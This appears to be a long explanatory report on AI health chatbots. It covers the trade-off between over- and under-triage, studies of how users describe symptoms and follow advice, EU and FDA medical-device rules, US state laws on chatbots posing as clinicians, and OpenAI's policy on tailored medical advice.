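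| When the chatbot recommends the emergency department | Emergencies sent | Emergencies missed | Others sent unnecessarily | Share of those sent who need it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only for unmistakable signs | 25 | 25 | 20 | 56% |
| When an emergency is likely | 35 | 15 | 60 | 37% |
| When an emergency is a real possibility | 42 | 8 | 150 | 22% |
| Whenever it can't rule one out | 47 | 3 | 290 | 14% |

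Each step down the table adds more unnecessary trips for every extra emergency caught. Going from the first row to the second catches ten more emergencies and sends 40 more people to the emergency department unnecessarily, or four for each emergency. The next step adds about 13 unnecessary trips per emergency, and the last adds 28. If a missed emergency is 20 times as bad as an unnecessary trip, recommending the emergency department for any real possibility of an emergency does the least total harm. If it's 100 times as bad, the most cautious rule does the least.

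Developers can avoid this trade-off only by making the chatbot better at telling the cases apart, through a better model or more facts about the patient. Claude Opus 4.7 made fewer errors of both kinds than GPT-5.4 when choosing letters, so it distinguished the cases better. Writing replies instead of choosing letters mostly replaced one kind of error with the other. When Opus wrote replies, it over-triaged about 27 fewer of the 527 cases but under-triaged about 98 more.

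Designers of older symptom checkers, which ask fixed questions, generally made them cautious. *Patient Navigation Behavior in a Symptom-Based Self-Triage Mobile App* notes that they often over-triage as a result, directing people to more urgent care than they need, and that systematic reviews have found no evidence of harm to patient safety. Unnecessary trips still take time and money.

### When people have to describe the case themselves

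In the tests described so far, researchers gave the chatbot the facts of each case. In a randomised study published in *Nature Medicine* in February 2026, Andrew Bean and colleagues at Oxford tested what happens when people have to supply the facts themselves. According to the University of Oxford's *New study warns of risks in AI chatbots giving medical advice* (2026), participants read scenarios written by doctors, such as a young man with a severe headache after a night out or a new mother who is constantly breathless and exhausted, and had to decide what might be wrong and what to do about it.

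The study had 1,298 participants in the UK. 404 Media's *Chatbots Make Terrible Doctors, New Study Finds* reports that the researchers randomly assigned participants to use one of three 2024 models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or a source of their own choice. The researchers also gave the scenarios directly to the models.

| | Identified a relevant condition | Chose the right level of care |
|---|---|---|
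| Models alone | 94.9% | More than half |
| People using the models | Less than 34.5% | Less than 45% |

The figures for conditions come from *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026), and the figures for care come from CancerConnect's *Are AI Chatbots Safe for Medical Advice?*. People who used the models did no better on either measure than people who used search engines, other sources or their own judgement.

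Most reports concentrated on the fall from 95% to about a third in how often the condition was correctly named. But someone with a dangerous headache doesn't have to name the disease, as long as they go to hospital. Accuracy in choosing the level of care fell much less, mainly because the models were much worse at that to begin with. Better communication alone would not have solved the problem, because even a participant who told the model every fact and followed its advice exactly would often have chosen the wrong care.

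Participants left facts out of what they told the chatbots because, as Bean told OPB in *ChatGPT might give you bad medical advice, studies warn* (2026), "People don't know what they are supposed to be telling the model". Small differences in wording produced very different answers. The replies often mixed good and bad suggestions, and participants could not tell them apart. Some also misunderstood or ignored the advice, according to Daily Sabah's *AI chatbots no better than traditional sources for health advice*.

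A chatbot that asks questions, like Google's Wayfinding AI, might get some of the missing facts from users. It would help less when a user gets three suggestions and picks the wrong one, which is a reason to put one clear recommendation first.

The participants were not ill, and that could affect the results either way. They could copy from a written scenario, while a real patient has to notice and describe the symptoms. But a real patient can answer questions that the scenario doesn't cover, and has more reason to take the answer seriously. The models are also two years old, so the study is better evidence about how communication between people and chatbots fails than about how often current chatbots lead people to the wrong care.

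### Whether people follow the advice

The best evidence from real users is about what they intended to do. *Demographics, Clinical Content, Use Patterns, and Care-Seeking Intent* (Marecka, Nowicka and colleagues, 2026) covers 116,890 completed sessions on Symptomate, a free symptom checker, between January and August 2025. Users chose between a fixed questionnaire and a chat version. The same medical software determined the level of care in both, and the language model in the chat version only handled the conversation. At the end, users could say what they planned to do.

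| Advice | Planned to follow it, chat | Planned to follow it, questionnaire |
|---|---|---|
| Self-care | 85.4% | 61.9% |
| Routine consultation | 28.5% | 32.3% |
| Consultation within 24 hours | 30.6% | 33.1% |
| Emergency room | 23.7% | 10.5% |
| Ambulance | 11.5% | 4.9% |

The chat version looks more persuasive at both extremes, but the comparison is weak. Only 31% of people who completed a chat and 6% of those who completed the questionnaire answered the survey. People also chose which version they used, and 46% of those who started a chat gave up before getting advice. The researchers worked for Infermedica, the company that makes Symptomate.

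The difference between the rows is more worrying than the difference between the columns. Most people planned to follow advice to stay at home, while fewer than one in four planned to follow advice to go to the emergency room. If chatbot users behave the same way, under-triage is more dangerous than its rate suggests, because most people who are wrongly reassured would accept the advice. Many unnecessary referrals would not lead to a visit.

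In the trade-off table, a chatbot that recommends emergency care whenever an emergency is a real possibility gives that advice to 42 of the 50 people who need it. If 24% of them follow it, as with Symptomate, about ten go. Switching to the most cautious rule would add only one more, while persuading twice as many people to follow the advice would add ten. The real numbers could be better, since Symptomate's 24% includes people who were right to doubt the advice, and the sickest may be more willing to go. Some of those who didn't follow the advice may have planned to see a doctor the same day instead.

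People remember following advice more often than they actually do. In *Factors Influencing the Use of Online Symptom Checkers in the United Kingdom*, about 60% of those who had received a recommendation said they followed the advice most of the time, and 28% said they always did. Most participants had used NHS 111, which they may trust more than a commercial website. The question was also about their general habits, and it's easier to say you usually follow advice than to go to hospital the night you're told to.

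Surveys of chatbot users cover both the care they sought and the care they avoided. Raynes and Maese, in *Americans Turning to AI to Supplement Healthcare Visits*, report a survey of more than 5,500 American adults in late 2025. Of those who had used AI for health information in the past 30 days, 14% said it had led them to skip a visit to a health care provider. Gallup estimates that this represents 14 million adults, which is hard to reconcile with its figure that 25% of Americans have used AI for health. There are roughly 265 million adults, and 14% of a quarter of them is only about 9 million.

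EMARKETER's *Consumers are letting chatbot advice decide whether they seek care* reports a much higher share from a commercial survey, in which 37% of people who used AI for health said the advice led them not to get care and 30% said it led them to get it. The 30-day limit in Gallup's question probably explains some of the difference from Gallup's result. In a British survey that Pharmacy Business reported, about a fifth of those who had used AI decided against a consultation after reading its advice.

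None of these figures shows how many people were wrong to skip a visit. The surveys count someone with a cold, who can safely stay home, the same as someone with ketoacidosis, who could die without care. The KFF poll has the same limitation. It found that 42% of people who asked AI about physical health did not follow up with a professional, according to JUCM, an urgent care journal, but many of them may have asked general questions that needed no follow-up.

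Researchers have measured what chatbots advise in written cases, what people choose when they imagine being ill, and what real users say they plan to do or remember doing. These studies did not check whether real users reached the care they needed, or whether their health improved as a result. *Mapping applications and evaluations of LLM-enabled AI chatbots for health purposes*, a review of earlier research on chatbots and symptoms, also found that the evidence was based largely on intentions rather than observed behaviour.

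The missing study would ask users for permission to link their chats to their medical records, as the London cancer researchers did with web searches. Doctors could then judge from the records what care each person needed, and compare it with what the chatbot advised and where the person went. People who never saw a doctor would not appear in those records, so the researchers would also have to contact them a week or two later to ask how they were.

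## How law and company rules separate information from medical advice

A developer generally doesn't have to show regulators that a chatbot's health advice is safe unless the law treats the chatbot as a medical device. The publisher of a medical encyclopedia has no such duty, so the developer's duty depends largely on whether the chatbot gives information, as an encyclopedia does, or advice on a patient's case.

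Medical device law applies to products, and whether a product counts as a medical device depends mainly on what its maker intends it to do. People may use it in other ways. For example, a woman who asks a chatbot what metformin does, and then mentions that she has been vomiting since Sunday, has moved from a general health question to a personal medical one while using the same product.

### Intended purpose in the European Union

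The EU's Medical Device Regulation covers products with a medical purpose, such as diagnosing, preventing, monitoring or treating illness in an individual. The maker declares the purpose and regulators assess it. *Reaching the last mile?* gives the example of a flat wooden stick, which is a food accessory if the maker sells it for ice lollies and a medical device if the maker sells it for holding down a patient's tongue.

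"Taking a daily walk can improve overall well-being" is ordinary wellness advice when a chatbot gives it to the general public. The same advice may count as therapy if the chatbot is for stroke survivors and presents walking as a way to recover movement. A chatbot that a hospital gives patients at discharge will probably be a medical device even if it provides only general information, but identical software may not be one if it is offered in an app store and makes no claims about a disease.

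Once software has a medical purpose, a provision called *Rule 11* usually decides its risk class:

| Class | Software | Who checks it |
|---|---|---|
| I | Has a medical purpose but meets none of the conditions below | The maker certifies it |
| IIa | Provides information for decisions about diagnosis or treatment | An outside body reviews some of the documents |
| IIb | As IIa, where a wrong decision could cause serious deterioration or lead to surgery | An outside body does a wider review, with audits |
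| III | As IIa, where a wrong decision could cause death or irreversible harm | An outside body does a full review, with full audits |

Makers of software in Class IIa or above also need clinical evidence and a quality management system, and any AI in the product counts as high-risk under the EU's AI Act. Clinician review of the output may keep software out of the higher classes, but software that supports diagnosis or treatment decisions can't be classed below IIa.

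### Assistant, educator, coach and clinical expert

*Reaching the last mile?* describes four roles that a health chatbot can play, with increasing medical authority. Two researchers in human–computer interaction made the first assessment, and four legal scholars reviewed it over three rounds.

| Role | What the chatbot does | Example | Likely status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant | Displays stored facts | Reads out the time for a tablet from the user's record | Not a device |
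| Educator | Explains | "What are common symptoms of a stroke?" | Usually not a device |
| Coach | Encourages healthy behaviour | Advises people not to smoke | Not a device if the advice is general, but probably one if it helps manage a disease |
| Clinical expert | Applies medical knowledge to the user's case | "Are my current symptoms a sign of a stroke?" | Device, generally Class IIa or higher |

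The educator's stroke question is a general health question, while the clinical expert's is a personal medical query that the chatbot can answer only by interpreting the user's symptoms.

The legal boundary differs slightly from the boundary between general and personal information. An assistant that reads a user's prescription back to him gives a personal answer, but it probably isn't a medical device because it interprets nothing. The researchers conclude that personalisation alone does not bring a chatbot under the regulation, and that general advice can if its purpose is medical. Branding doesn't settle the matter either, since a chatbot called "AI doctor" may only provide education.

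Regulators also judge a chatbot by its intended role, not by each reply. A chatbot meant to educate doesn't become a medical device because it once interprets someone's symptoms. If it keeps doing so, regulators may decide that its maker has misdescribed it. When a chatbot has several roles, regulators usually treat the whole product according to the role with the highest risk.

### From explaining to telling someone what to do

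The researchers call the other main factor *actionability*, meaning how directly a reply guides what the user does about diagnosis, monitoring or treatment. Suppose a user asks whether he is right to take his anticoagulant, a drug that prevents blood clots, in the morning. If the chatbot replies that his record gives the time as noon, it is retrieving a fact. The reply "No, you are supposed to take that at noon" gives him the same information but also corrects his treatment, which may support classifying the chatbot as a device.

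Advising users to see a clinician does not by itself give a product a medical purpose, and the researchers note that regulators often encourage such generic advice for safety. A product is more likely to be regulated when it systematically evaluates what users report and makes a recommendation for each case.

Warnings that begin with "if" are harder to classify. The researchers say that a chatbot comes closer to being a device when it tells users that if they have facial drooping and arm weakness, they may be having a stroke and should seek emergency care. But they consider a standard message that follows a questionnaire item on self-harm generally safe from regulation. That message begins "If you are having thoughts of harming yourself" and suggests a number to call.

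The two warnings have the same grammar but seem to differ in what the software does before displaying them. Everyone who answers the self-harm item gets the same message, whereas a chatbot that assesses reported symptoms and then chooses a warning is triaging. On this reading, "Anyone taking metformin who is vomiting and breathing fast should call 999" is probably safe if the chatbot gives it to everyone who asks about side effects.

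Clarifying questions are also a borderline case. The researchers rate the likelihood of regulation as low to moderate when a chatbot asks follow-up questions to adapt its advice, depending on whether it uses the replies to guide diagnosis, monitoring or treatment. In their example, a user says she is going abroad and the chatbot reminds her to carry her prescription. A chatbot that asks how bad someone's diarrhoea is in order to decide whether they should stop their tablets is much closer to guiding treatment.

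All of this is the interpretation of one team of researchers, who warn that regulators may disagree and that every product needs its own legal review.

### Symptoms that nobody asked for

Users can ask a chatbot medical questions even if its maker doesn't intend it for that purpose. According to *Reaching the last mile?*, general-purpose chatbots such as ChatGPT typically fall outside the Medical Device Regulation because their makers don't intend them for medical purposes and include disclaimers against relying on them for health advice. A disclaimer can therefore be useful to the company even if it does little to help a user decide whether to see a doctor.

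A chatbot made for health questions invites people to mention their own illnesses. If its developers can guarantee that it ignores those details, the chatbot's legal status may not change. If it uses them to personalise replies or guide decisions, that can indicate a medical purpose. EU privacy law applies in both cases, because even receiving or storing the details counts as processing health data.

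This gives developers an incentive to let chatbots ignore personal details. When the woman on metformin mentions vomiting and then asks about ibuprofen, disregarding the vomiting is the legally cautious choice, at least under device law, because the chatbot then gives only general information. But following that answer could harm her kidneys.

The researchers found a similar problem with questionnaires that ask patients about suicidal thoughts. A maker who ignores the answers may be liable under national law for failing to prevent foreseeable harm. But a chatbot that automatically alerts a clinician is probably a Class IIb device, and one that provides crisis counselling may be a Class III device. A standard message with a helpline number avoids both problems, although the person in danger then has to make the call.

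A generative chatbot called Prof. Valmed gained Class IIb certification under the European system for supporting decisions about diagnosis and treatment. It retrieves material from a controlled database, so its makers can trace an answer to its source. The researchers knew of no certified chatbot that relied on a language model alone.

### What the FDA leaves alone

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices in the United States, publishes examples of health software that it doesn't regulate. Some of this software is not a device. The rest may be, but it poses so little risk that the agency chooses not to enforce the rules, a policy it calls *enforcement discretion*.

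General patient education is in the first group. FDA's *Examples of Software Functions That Are NOT Medical Devices* allows such software to filter information by a patient's characteristics, as long as it doesn't assess the patient's case or replace a professional's judgement. Its examples include software that suggests questions to ask a doctor, finds the nearest medical facility, or lists emergency hotlines and nurse advice lines. A chatbot could therefore help a user prepare for an appointment and find a clinic without becoming a medical device.

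The page makes a similar distinction for test results. Software that displays a result with general information about the test is not a device unless its maker intends it to interpret the result. Explaining what a liver test measures would not make the software a device, but judging whether a patient's result is worrying probably would.

Most symptom checkers are in the enforcement discretion group. The FDA lists software that takes a checklist of common signs and symptoms and returns possible conditions, with advice on when to see a professional, and software that uses a questionnaire to recommend the most suitable type of health care facility. It also lists software that covers interactions between herbs and drugs, and software that reports drug interactions and side effects based on a patient's age, diagnosis and current medicines.

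The FDA chooses not to enforce its rules on some software that performs triage, though it could reverse that choice. In Europe, the same software would probably need approval from an outside body. The FDA's examples of such software describe checklists and questionnaires, so it is unclear how far they cover a chatbot that accepts any message and writes a new reply each time.

### Decision support for professionals

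In January 2026 the FDA revised its guidance on software that helps clinicians make decisions, and replaced that version with another on 29 January. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains which of these tools the law excludes from the definition of a device. To qualify, software must meet four conditions:

1. It does not analyse medical images or signals from tests and sensors.
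2. It works with medical information, such as symptoms, test results or clinical guidelines.
3. It supports or makes recommendations to a health care professional.
4. It lets the professional check the basis for each recommendation, so that they don't rely mainly on the software.

Consumer chatbots can't use this exclusion when they make recommendations to patients, because the third and fourth conditions require the recommendations to be for a health care professional. The guidance states that software making recommendations to patients or caregivers does "meet the definition of a device". Under its other policies, the FDA may still choose not to enforce device requirements for some of this software, such as a symptom questionnaire for patients.

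The regulatory status of the same output can therefore depend on who reads it. The FDA does not intend to enforce its device rules when software suggests one approved antibiotic to a doctor based on the patient's symptoms and history, but that policy does not cover software that makes the same suggestion to the patient.

The FDA also considers urgency. It may be lenient with a tool that estimates a patient's future risk of heart trouble for a clinician, but it still oversees one that predicts the risk for the next 24 hours. A clinician in a hurry is unlikely to have time to check the software's reasoning, and a frightened patient at home is even less likely to manage it.

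### The August 2026 discussion paper

On 18 August 2026 the FDA asked for comments on how to regulate medical devices that use generative AI. The FDA says on the web page for its paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, that the paper is not guidance, changes no policy, and leaves open whether its ideas would need new legislation.

The paper assesses risk on two scales. The first is how independently the software acts, from giving information, to telling the user what to do, to acting by itself. The second is how much harm a wrong output could cause. Innolitics, a consultancy that helps companies get devices approved, reports in *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) that the FDA's low-risk example is suggesting hydrocortisone cream for poison ivy, while its high-risk example is advising someone with chest pain whether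 to go to the emergency department.

That second example is hard to reconcile with the FDA's older list. The agency leaves alone questionnaires that recommend a type of health care facility because they pose "lower risk to the public", and these include questionnaires that recommend the emergency department to someone with chest pain. The discussion paper doesn't withdraw the list, so for now the FDA holds both positions.

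*FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026), a summary by the law firm Hall Render, explains that the FDA thinks a reply can become more directive as it becomes more specific and personal, even if it never uses "should" or "recommend". The FDA also thinks that adding "talk to your doctor" may not make the reply any less directive. It is considering the harm from both over-triage and under-triage.

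Conversations are a particular concern because a chatbot might begin with general information and become more directive as the user adds details, as Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) notes. According to Innolitics, the FDA would judge a conversation by how it could realistically develop. The proposed tests would also check whether a device asks follow-up questions, how quickly it recognises an emergency during a conversation, and whether it can adjust a dose for a patient's kidney function, and they would count refusing too often as a failure.

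Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) points out that the FDA's paper does not say which generative AI functions are devices. This is the paper's biggest gap. A company can't use it to find out whether its health chatbot needs approval, and formal guidance could take months or years.

### What businesses and health care providers want

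The FDA received more than 500 comments, according to *GenAI*, an article from RAPS, a society of regulatory professionals. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business federation, supports the two scales in principle in *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), but says that companies can't yet tell where a product belongs on them. It wants objective criteria and worked examples. It accepts that "talk to your doctor" doesn't make directive advice less directive, but argues that developers learn from this only what doesn't help.

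The Chamber also objects to treating software as riskier just because patients use it. It contrasts a tool that gathers information for a future appointment with one that recommends changing a medicine immediately. The contrast is fair, but the FDA is concerned because patients are less able than clinicians to spot a wrong answer, which is true with both tools. The first tool is safer because a clinician sees the information before anybody acts on it.

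Health care providers are more concerned with who is responsible when something goes wrong. *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that provider groups want the FDA to make technology companies responsible for safety and performance, because those companies are best placed to evaluate their own tools. The case is even stronger for consumer chatbots, since often no doctor is in the conversation to share the blame.

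The FDA also asked whether it could accept more uncertainty before a product goes on sale in return for closer monitoring afterwards. Innolitics, a consultancy, strongly favours this, arguing that a study before launch tests one fixed version while monitoring catches failures that nobody predicted. Innolitics has an interest in the answer because its clients would save money. However, monitoring would reveal that a chatbot had missed an emergency only after the fact, and only if the developer learned what happened to the user after the chat.

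### Five answers under two sets of rules

The table applies these sources to the five earlier metformin answers, as if a health chatbot had given them in the EU or the United States with local emergency numbers. No regulator has ruled on these answers, so the classifications are inferences.

| What the chatbot does | EU device rules | FDA policy |
|---|---|---|
| Explains how metformin works | Educator, not a device | Patient education, not a device |
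| Lists side effects and gives everyone the same emergency warning | Educator with generic safety advice, probably not a device | Patient education, probably not a device |
| Explains how common diarrhoea is, then asks about the user's own | Depends on how it uses the reply | Depends on how it uses the reply |
| Advises a user with diarrhoea on tablets and whom to call | Clinical expert, Class IIa or higher | Device, which the FDA might or might not leave alone |
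| Tells a user who is vomiting and breathing fast to call an ambulance | Triage, possibly Class III | Device, and high on both of the 2026 scales if it directs care |

If one chatbot fills all of these roles, a European maker can't certify only the last two rows and treat the rest as an encyclopedia, because the highest-risk role would normally decide the regulatory status of the whole product. The maker can either accept regulation of the whole chatbot, including its explanations of how metformin works, or restrict it to general answers and hope that it reliably keeps to them.

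### The warning that fits best

A product comes closer to regulation as its warnings become more specific to the user. A standard warning about lactic acidosis is easy to defend as information. But to move that warning to the top of the reply because a user is vomiting and breathing fast, the software has to assess her symptoms, which suggests a medical purpose. *Reaching the last mile?* describes the resulting choice for designers between building the features that help users most and keeping the product in a lower-risk category.

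For ambiguous questions, the conflict is small. The best reply to "What are the side effects of metformin?" is often a general answer with a conditional warning, which is also easy to defend as patient education.

The conflict is serious once a user has described symptoms. If a chatbot still gives only the standard list and warning, she has to recognise that it applies to her, and some people won't. Yet there are good reasons to ask for evidence before software assesses her symptoms. In tests, chatbots have underestimated the urgency of clear emergencies, and someone who would have ignored a vague answer may be persuaded by a specific one, such as "this can wait until Monday". Device law allows tailored advice but requires the developer to prove that the advice is good.

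Whether that burden is justified depends on what happens to the products that can't meet it. If their makers remove the tailored warnings, the products will look safer on paper but give users worse answers. If users then take the same questions to a general-purpose chatbot, they may get tailored advice from a product that no device regulator has tested. The Chamber warns that sharp category boundaries encourage companies to design around the boundary instead of the risk, and removing the warnings would be an example.

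A developer could reduce the danger by letting the software use a person's symptoms only to make advice more urgent, never to reassure. If it missed a danger sign, the user would still get the standard answer and warning. Some risk would remain because some users would take the absence of an urgent message as good news, and false alarms would send others to hospital unnecessarily. In Europe, the software would probably still count as assessing individual cases, so this design would not make it easier to sell there.

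### State laws on chatbots that pose as clinicians

American states license doctors and nurses, and they have begun to apply the same idea to chatbots. One reason to do so is that many health chatbots present themselves as medical experts. *Reaching the last mile?* cites a September 2024 survey of 1,055 customised health chatbots in which 59% did this, for example by using "Doctor" or "Nurse" in the name or description. None had approval from European, American or Australian device regulators.

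California's Assembly Bill 489, in effect since January 2026, prohibits developers and operators of AI systems from using terms that imply a licensed human professional is providing care or advice, whether in advertising or in the chat. Professional licensing boards can enforce it. The law mainly addresses impersonation, so a chatbot can comply while giving detailed advice on metformin, as long as it doesn't imply that a nurse is providing it. A chatbot called "AI doctor" that only explains anatomy might avoid European device rules but still violate the California law.

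Illinois went further in August 2025, but only for mental health. Its Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act prohibits companies from offering therapy through AI unless a licensed professional conducts it, with fines of up to $10,000 per violation. Self-help and educational materials are exempt if they don't claim to offer therapy, so Illinois also has to separate information from treatment. Nevada's Assembly Bill 406, also from 2025, bars AI providers from claiming that their systems can provide professional mental or behavioural health care.

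New York's Senate Bill 7263, as introduced in 2025, would make a chatbot's operator liable for substantive advice that would amount to unlicensed practice if a person gave it. Telling users that they are talking to a machine would not be a defence. The bill would directly cover answers to personal medical questions. It could also give operators a reason to refuse questions they could answer safely, because it may be hard to know in advance which replies a court would consider the practice of medicine.

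### OpenAI's rule on tailored advice

OpenAI's usage policy of 29 October 2025 prohibits using its services for "tailored advice that requires a license", including medical advice, without appropriate involvement by a licensed professional. Social media posts claimed that ChatGPT would stop answering health questions. Karan Singhal, who leads health AI at OpenAI, replied that this was not a new change to its terms and that "model behavior remains unchanged". OpenAI's earlier rules for developers included a similar ban on tailored medical advice without review by a qualified professional.

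The policy governs what people do with OpenAI's services, which makes it easier to reconcile with ChatGPT's unchanged behaviour. A company that used the services to run an unsupervised online clinic would clearly breach the policy, but a man who asks ChatGPT about his own diarrhoea isn't advising anybody. OpenAI's behaviour guidelines cover how ChatGPT should answer him.

That explanation fits OpenAI's own health products less well. Ten weeks after the policy took effect, the company announced a health section that could use people's medical records. If the section uses a patient's kidney results to answer his question about metformin, the answer is tailored in the ordinary sense, and no doctor reads it before he does. OpenAI can still say the answer doesn't require a licence, because it describes the product as support for medical care, not as a tool for diagnosis or treatment.

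The policy doesn't define "requires a license", so much depends on how those words are read. Explaining what a kidney result means probably doesn't require a license, but telling the user to halve his dose because of it probably does, at least if a person says it. "People with a result like yours often need a lower dose, so ask your pharmacist before the next tablet" falls between the two and may be the most useful of the three. Under the FDA's proposed approach, the advice to ask a pharmacist wouldn't necessarily make that statement less directive.
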